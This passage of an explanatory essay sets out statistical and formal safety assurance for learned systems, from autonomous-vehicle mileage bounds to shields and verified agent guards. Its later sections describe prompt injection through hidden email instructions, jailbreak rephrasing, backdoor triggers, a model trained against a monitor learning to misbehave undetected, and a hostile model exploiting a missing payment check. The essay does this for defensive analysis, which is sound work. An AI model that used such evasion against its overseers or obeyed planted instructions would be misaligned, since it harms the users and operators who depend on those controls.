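- *Nobody gains by finding failures.* Otherwise someone will look for them, and the rate on ordinary inputs no longer applies.
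- *The test inputs come from the use that the claim describes.*
- *Testers can recognize a violation when they see one.*
- *The tolerable rate is within reach of testing.* One failure in a billion usually is not.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) favour statistical guarantees because failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model is unlikely. They call the operating distribution the *operational profile*. The failure rate under this distribution is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

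### Writing the claim down

A complete claim fits into one sentence:

> Version *V* of *the component* violates *the property* on at most *this share* of inputs from *this source*, with *this confidence*, assuming *these conditions*.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented example that can fill it in. A monitor in a self-driving car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The log contains 50,000 decisions from one set of driving conditions. Two of the interventions were unnecessary, and twice the monitor allowed a manoeuvre that it should have stopped. The Clopper-Pearson limit for two failures gives this claim:

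> With 95% confidence, version 5.2 of the monitor wrongly allows a dangerous manoeuvre in at most 1.3 of every 10,000 decisions at urban intersections with traffic lights, in dry daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. This bound assumes that the logged decisions are independent, that their labels are correct and that later traffic resembles the logged traffic.

The upper limit depends heavily on the choice of denominator. If one decision in 1,000 involves real danger, the log contains about 50 dangerous situations, of which the monitor missed two. The upper limit on the share of dangers it misses is about 12%.

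Salako and Muhammad accept that decisions are at best approximately independent, because successive ones often concern the same situation. If each encounter at an intersection produced 100 decisions, the log would cover only 500 encounters, and two bad ones would put the limit at about 1.25% of encounters. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the monitor had not braked, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a model. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

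### Properties that fit

**Errors of a diagnostic model.** Patients do not search for scans that fool the model, and follow-up tests often reveal its mistakes. The condition most likely to fail is that the sample matches the population. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 82% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only 15% are correct, even if both error rates stay the same. To show that the model misses fewer than 1% of cases, the tester also needs at least 299 people with the disease, and a random sample from the screening programme would need about 30,000 people to include that many.

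**Wrongful refusals.** A chatbot that declines a harmless request usually wastes only a little of the user's time, and few people try to provoke such refusals. The main difficulty is recognizing which refusals are wrongful, since a question about drug doses may be harmless from a nurse and worrying from someone else. Suppose one reviewer calls 40 of 1,000 sampled refusals wrongful, and another calls 70 of the same 1,000 wrongful. Their counts differ by 30, while the sampling error on the lower count is about 12 either way. A bigger sample will not resolve the disagreement.

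**Differences in error between groups.** The smallest group usually limits how small a difference a tester can measure, and that limit may be larger than the tolerable difference. To estimate the difference between two error rates near 5% to within one percentage point, a tester needs about 3,650 people from each group. If one group makes up 1% of users, a simple random sample would need about 365,000 people to include enough of that group. Sampling the group separately requires far fewer people.

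**Everyday harmful answers.** Replaying conversations, as OpenAI did, can measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in ordinary use. However, some users want such answers, so the condition that nobody gains from failures is the least likely to hold. The measured rate reflects only how many attackers there were, and how skilled they were, when the sample was taken, so a newly published jailbreak could raise the actual rate within a day.

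**Perception errors in a defined operating domain.** A developer can use sampling to estimate how often a car's camera system misses pedestrians on dry city streets by day, but the estimate applies only while the car stays within those conditions. The tolerable failure rate is often so low that it is hard to verify. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it may fail dangerously only once in 10,000 hours, the tolerable rate is one in 360 million decisions, and the test needs more than a billion independent decisions without a failure.

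### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving would show that self-driving cars are safe. Their benchmark was American drivers' 2013 record of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
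| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show an improvement on human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row uses the zero-failure bound. The bottom row assumes that the tester also wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which requires

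$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

miles, where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ is the car's true rate. The gap between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. For a 5% improvement in deaths, the figure is 215 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety".

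A large improvement is much easier to show than a small one. If a car's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that the car is safer than human drivers.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. That total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's test, but their test requires those miles to be free of deaths and to come from one unchanging system, while developers usually update their software as they go. The comparison group also differs, because Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), while the figure of 1.09 deaths covers all American roads and vehicles.

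For serious injuries, however, the sample is already informative. Waymo reported that over about 220 million miles through March 2026, its cars had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. This implies about three crashes instead of 50. Allowing for chance in the count of three, the reduction is at least 84% at 95% confidence, if the human benchmark is accurate.

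TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study, which also covered less serious crashes, found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. The city accounts for only 7% of the miles that Waymo reported through March, so a poor record there would hardly affect an overall rate, and passengers in Austin would need a separate estimate.

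### One failure in a billion flight hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a far stricter limit for civil transport aircraft of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The limit excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software should not be exempt when engineers quantify other risks.

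The zero-failure bound calls for three billion hours of testing. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief in the light of the test results. For an observer with no prior idea of a system's reliability, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

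$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same rule, it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to first failure would be ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would appear after 114 years on average.

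Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap, because the common ones appear early, leaving the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

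### Bringing in earlier evidence

Testers usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much such a prior belief can shorten a driving test. An assessor begins with confidence $\theta$ that a car meets its engineering goal, which in their example is a death rate one hundredth of the human drivers' rate. The method assumes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that confidence. For a test without deaths, this distribution assigns probability $\theta$ to a death rate exactly at the goal and the remaining probability to a rate just above that of human drivers.

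With $\theta = 90\%$, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. With $\theta = 10\%$, it takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

The lower figure depends heavily on the prior. The odds that the car is too dangerous start at 1 to 9 and must fall to 1 to 19, so the test only has to cut them roughly in half. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would complete 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time.

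The source of the 90% therefore matters. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so reaching 90% requires eight successes in eight uses on products similar to the new one. Proving by driving alone that even one car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system without machine learning as a more realistic source. It can stop the car safely, and engineers can verify it by conventional means.

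Assessing a software update also requires a prior. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the old version's 69 million because the assessor has strong prior evidence that the old version met its goal, but only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

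### Redundant systems

Engineers often combine several unreliable parts into a reliable whole. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote once a second. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input about three times in a trillion, and the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the system's probability of failing in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

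Different programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random 10% of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000. The same inputs may well be hard for networks trained on similar data.

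John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli recount that joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. Such experiments can refute independence but cannot confirm it at the level aviation needs. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as expected, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

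### Is 99% free of collisions safe enough?

Simulation makes it easy to collect many samples of dangerous situations. Researchers tested Interfuser, an AI driving system, in an emergency-braking scenario in the CARLA simulator, with settings that included the speed of the car ahead, how hard it braked and the weather. For this scenario, their method supports claims such as "with 99.9% confidence, the system avoids a collision with a probability of at least 99%". A direct test of this claim would need only 688 runs without a collision.

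A bound of 99% would not be enough for a car on the road. If a car meets such a situation once every 1,000 miles, a 1% collision rate would mean a collision every 100,000 miles, more than five times the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles. The true rate may be much lower, but the claim does not rule out a rate of 1%. The 99.9% does not help, because it describes the reliability of the test.

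Sampling can support a useful claim about reported crashes, namely that this scenario alone does not produce more of them than human drivers have in total. For that to be true, the failure rate would have to be below 0.19%. Showing this at 99.9% confidence takes about 3,600 runs without a failure, or about six days of simulation at the speed the researchers report.

The result also assumes that the sampled conditions match those on real roads and that the simulator reproduces the failures that would happen outside it. Random sampling made every value in a setting's range equally likely, but on real roads some combinations of fog, rain and traffic are more common than others. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists the effect of simulator fidelity as an open question, and finds that neither scenario tests nor road miles are better in every case.

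The driving researchers also ran a genetic algorithm, which searches for failures by altering the most promising cases. In a scenario where the car followed a pedestrian, the algorithm found six violations of the required 20-centimetre distance, although that scenario had passed the 99% check. The results are compatible because up to 1% of cases could still fail.

### What standards ask for

Among road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform inadequately, for example by failing to recognize a pedestrian in glare. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) quotes its stopping rule for road tests:

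$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance to drive without hazardous behaviour, $A_H$ is the tolerable rate of that behaviour and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of passing a system that exceeds that rate. This is the zero-failure bound again. With the human death rate and $\alpha = 5\%$, it gives 275 million miles. The system fails the test if it behaves hazardously before completing the distance $\tau$. The tester must also argue that the routes cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, and driving farther on the same roads does not establish that. Salako and Muhammad also describe ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both standards to AI components, and UL 4600, which gives a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims.

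The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for something close to the claim template in its guidance on machine learning. In the second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, the agency expects applicants to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and give quantified bounds on how well performance carries over to new inputs. The concept paper is not legally binding.

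ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Neither part sets an acceptable failure rate.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify a maximum error rate, confidence level or sample size. A provider who declares 97% accuracy after testing 100 cases has much weaker evidence than one who tested 10,000. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 7.6% for three errors in 100 cases and about 3.3% for 300 errors in 10,000.

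## Safety properties that need protection against a search for failures

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The protection has to suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article does not specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing.

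An error rate measured on ordinary inputs does not show that a provider has met these duties, because attackers choose their inputs. The table lists properties for which such a rate is misleading.

| Property | Who or what searches | Best evidence available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses to help with catastrophic misuse | Determined users | Declared attack effort |
| An agent ignores instructions hidden in documents | Whoever writes the documents | Declared attack effort for the model, and proofs for actions that ordinary code controls |
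| A filter catches malware or banned content | The people whose files or posts it blocks | Certificates for small edits, and declared attack effort for anything larger |
| A model contains no backdoor | Whoever trained it or supplied its data | None that covers every trigger |
| A reward model or monitor stays accurate | The process that trains a system against it | None in advance |

### What the search does to a measured rate

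Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one useful answer. They can keep rephrasing the request, and if they publish a wording that works, later users don't need to search. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, and that users got around its safeguards within a day. Certificates for text cover changes to a few tokens, but not a rewritten request. The best a developer can offer is therefore evidence that capable attackers tried and failed, and Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences they attacked.

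An attacker who hides an instruction in a document can also test it beforehand. If the victim uses a commercial assistant, the attacker can open an account with the same assistant and refine the document in private. The victim's provider may see only the final version.

Malware authors can also test their files against a filter before releasing them. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of malicious files. An author who generates 3,000 variants, each with an independent 0.1% chance of passing, has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound, but here it helps the attacker. The author can then send that file to a million computers, and the filter will miss every copy.

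Someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, so they do not need to search for a failure. Tests may never reveal the trigger, and a client who does not trust the developer therefore needs other evidence, such as records of who could change the training code and data.

For reward models and monitors, the search for failures happens during training. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The number of flags falls either way, so developers need a check that was not used in training to tell the two cases apart.

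### No formal definition to prove

A solver can only check a condition that it can evaluate, and nobody has written one for "gives no useful help toward a weapon". Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and what equipment they have. Answers that are harmless individually may also complete a plan when someone combines them.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Defining this directly would need a very detailed model of the world, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts. The alternative is to forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

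Developers can substitute a proxy for harmlessness, such as a score below 0.5 from a classifier of dangerous text. This condition is precise, and for a small enough network a solver might prove that it always holds. But text that scores below 0.5 could still be harmful, so the proof wouldn't guarantee harmlessness.

Language models can translate a written policy into formal rules, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that the rules tend to be well-formed but don't match the policy's meaning. For example, a company might want to keep customer data from leaving the firm. A rule that allows email only to addresses at the company's domain would still permit a message to an internal mailing list with outside members. A proof that the software obeys this rule would be correct but give false assurance that customer data stays inside the company.

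A theoretical limit also applies, though it probably matters less in practice. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that if cases can be arbitrarily complex, no finite formal verifier can certify every compliant one, however much computing power it has. Such a verifier can still be sound. It can reject whatever it cannot certify, and engineers can build systems whose outputs are simple enough to check.

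### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs from a system's outputs to their effects on the world. Their approach, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

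For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would describe other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. If one of the model's assumptions failed during the drive, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core rules.

They rank verifiers by the strength of the assurance:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
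| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that results are comparable between systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content |
| 4 | Searches for failures automatically, using the system's responses |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states in the search |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every input |
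| 7 | Combines such coverage with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | Also gives a bound on how much it has covered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that strong guarantees require level 8 or higher on their scale. Level 9 includes both bounds on the failure rate and proofs that no behaviour in the model causes a failure, but a bound on the rate does not protect against an adversary. To account for adversaries, they suggest having the world model list everything a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every item on the list. As the list grows, the verifier can prove fewer useful actions safe.

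They also calculate how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 99.9% when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% when it is one in a thousand. This calculation treats the errors as chance events, but an adversary would try to steer the system into situations where the model is wrong.

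The idea has had some influence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

### Critics and replies

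Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are intractable to reason about. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than current tools can usefully verify. The results of complete solvers on GPT-2 support this objection, but the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues does not depend on verifying weights. They would accept a guarantee about each output, even if nobody can interpret the system that produced it.

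Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality. One proposal would require a proof that each sequence a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues' list of near-term projects includes a narrower version, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could prove that a machine correctly checks each order against a list of prohibited sequences, but this would not show that unlisted sequences are harmless.

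*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the related criticism that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model leaves out something important. In one of its examples, a deceptive policy passes as optimal because the model underestimates the risk of detection.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on tests alone, because tests also assume that later inputs resemble earlier ones. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate about one plan that works, while the defender's has to be accurate about every plan the system might follow.

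A third dispute concerns whether verified software could replace learned components. Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method converted what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly concedes that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognizes their mother the way they do.

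ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, but the programme has changed course. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's actions against mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency cancelled a planned machine-learning project because frontier models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for that project had gone to verification tools, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the first applications would be in cybersecurity.

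This new focus looks well chosen, because proofs about ordinary code are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. This progress does not make a language model's weights easier to verify, but it helps with a different strategy.

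### Enforcing the property outside the component

Engineers can write ordinary code that checks every action a learned component outputs and blocks the forbidden ones. They then need to verify only that code, rather than prove that the component never outputs a forbidden action.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu combined the two kinds of proof in an early version of this idea, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). They suggest proving that a network behaves correctly within certain input regions and adding a guard that takes a fail-safe action when an input falls outside them. On an ACAS Xu network, their method proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong advisories.

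For a language model, the guard has to work without any proof about the network. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the model as a procedure that may return any action. They prove in Dafny that the surrounding software satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions. The proof does not depend on the model's training, intentions or capability, so it holds for a hostile model as well as a helpful one. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents.

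The method covers rules about actions, such as which files an agent may delete or which servers it may contact, but not truthfulness or deception, which depend on what the agent's words mean. It also assumes that every external effect passes through the checked interface. A bug in the operating system might let an effect bypass that interface, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well.

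### A shield and a statistical gate

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, compare such a guard with a statistical one. Access control is the software that decides who may read or change which records. In their design, a learned component proposes an answer $a$ to each request $x$, and a deterministic *shield* then applies a list of forbidden requests, $H$:

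$$\sigma(x,a) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & \text{if } x \in H \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The refusal does not depend on $a$. An attacker who controls the learned component completely, including its training data, still cannot get a request in $H$ granted, as long as the shield runs on every request and reads it correctly.

The statistical gate uses conformal prediction, calibrated on past requests that deserved refusal. With a 5% target, the gate grants on average at most 5% of the requests that deserve refusal, if new requests come from the same source as the old ones. An attacker who alters requests breaks that condition, and the bound no longer applies. Even without an attack, the failures can fall on the most important requests, because the bound covers only the average. In a test on an invented policy, a gate with a 5% target granted 4.6% of the requests in $H$, and the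 shield granted none.

The shield guarantees that no request in $H$ is granted, but $H$ can be a small share of all requests. On a document-management policy based on a real case study, the learned component alone granted 41% of the requests in $H$, and the shield blocked all of them. Because $H$ covered only 4.2% of possible requests, the shield reduced the overall rate of wrongful grants only from 30.3% to 28.4%.

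A longer list would protect more, but people write these lists by hand and often get them wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had one author and three Claude models turn written policies into rules for $H$. Of the rules that the author and each model wrote for explicit restrictions, between 50% and 70% blocked requests that the full policy allows. For example, one policy sentence reads "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", but another rule in the policy lets auditors read invoices. Used unchecked, the lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of all permitted requests. Twelve of the models' 113 rules blocked nothing because they matched no request.

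An exhaustive check is possible here and better than sampling. A 2014 laptop checked all the candidate rules against every possible request, up to 794,250 per policy, in about a tenth of a second. A rule that wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 requests has a 51% chance of passing a test of 1,000 random requests.

The shield also needs complete and correct information about each request. When some attributes were missing in the invented policy, the shield failed to recognize 59.8% of the requests in $H$. A learned component that approved every request then got all of those through, while an honest one granted 2.8% of the requests in $H$. The shield could refuse any request with missing attributes, but this would block some legitimate requests and would not help if an attacker supplied false attributes.

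*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies false readings in mobile networks where a monitor decides when to take control away from a learned policy. Engineers can use the rate of random measurement errors to bound the risk, but an adversary's errors have no such rate. Signed messages do not solve the problem, because a phone can deliberately create a bad radio condition and then report it truthfully.

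The guarantee fails, for example, when a monitor reads four accurate thermometers and an attacker may have taken over any two. If two show 20 degrees and two show 90, either pair could be compromised, and no program can tell which. With five thermometers, at least three still show the true temperature. In general, if the attacker controls $q$ channels, the monitor must be able to recognize danger after losing any $2q$ of them. If the engineers know of one thermometer that the attacker cannot touch, that one is enough, however many others are compromised.

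### An email assistant that can pay bills

Suppose a small company uses a language model to read its email, answer customers and pay invoices. The company might make five safety claims about the model, each needing different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant misstates the amount or due date of at most 0.5% of ordinary invoices. | A sampled check. At 95% confidence, this takes 598 random invoices without an error. |
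| It never pays anyone outside an approved list, or more than £500 a day in total. | A proof about the payment code that covers every possible output of the model |
| A slight change to the pixels of a scanned invoice does not change how the assistant's image classifier sorts it. | A certificate from randomized smoothing for each image, with a stated radius |
| Hidden instructions cannot make it send a misleading message to an approved contact. | Declared attack effort, because no proof is available |
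| The model has no backdoor. | No test can show this. The company needs records of how the developer trained the model, and limits on what a backdoor could do. |

The payment code can be very short. It allows a payment of amount $a$ to payee $p$ only if

$$a > 0, \qquad p \in L, \qquad T + a \le 500$$

where $L$ is the approved list and $T$ is the total already paid that day. The code then adds $a$ to $T$. Since $T$ starts at zero and no permitted payment can take it above 500, the limit holds after any sequence of requests.

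The condition $a > 0$ is easy to forget, and a test with realistic invoices would never reveal that it was missing. Without it, a hostile model could request a payment of −£10,000. The bank would ignore the request, but the code would lower $T$ by £10,000. The model could then pay out £10,400 and leave the recorded total at £400. A verifier that considers every possible amount would find this flaw.

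Suppose an email contains an invisible instruction for the assistant to send £4,800 to a stranger. Even if the model obeys every time, the code refuses the payment because the stranger is not on the list and the amount is over the limit. A dishonest supplier who is on the list could still obtain up to £500 a day. If the owner reviews the payments every Sunday night, a fully hostile model can misdirect at most £3,500 between reviews.

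This protection depends on a few conditions outside the proof. The assistant must have no other way to pay, such as a browser that is logged in to the bank. It also must not be able to edit the approved list, or someone could email it a request to add a new supplier. Two payments that arrive at the same moment must not both read the old value of $T$.

The code cannot judge what a message means. A hijacked assistant could write to the bookkeeper, an approved contact, and ask them to make an urgent transfer manually. It could also tell a supplier that a blocked payment had gone through. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of transaction agents in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably produce safe results. The company could require a person to approve unusual messages, but the attacker would then try to deceive that person.

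Article 15 would probably not apply to this assistant, because the EU AI Act does not classify handling ordinary office email as high-risk. Article 15 would cover a similar assistant that screened job applications.

### When worst-case demands are too strict

Protection against every possible attack can cost more than the attacks. Suppose an online shop filters fake product reviews. Spammers make 50 attempts a week, 20% succeed, and removing each fake costs £2 of a moderator's time, so the attacks cost the shop about £1,000 a year. A more robust filter that rejected many genuine reviews could easily cost more than that, so the shop can reasonably measure its losses and accept them.

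This reasoning holds if each successful attack does only minor, reversible harm, the shop would notice a change in time to respond, and attackers cannot easily repeat a success. If a spammer finds a wording that always passes and posts 10,000 copies overnight, the clean-up costs £20,000. Ordinary code can prevent this by limiting reviews per hour. The payment limit does the same for the email assistant. Once the owner knows they can lose at most £3,500, it may be sensible to use a model that attackers can sometimes fool.

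The objection does not hold for catastrophic misuse. If one success could cause £10 billion of damage, even a one-in-a-million chance per year means an expected loss of £10,000 a year. No record of failed attacks can establish a probability that low. A method that works will also attract more attackers.
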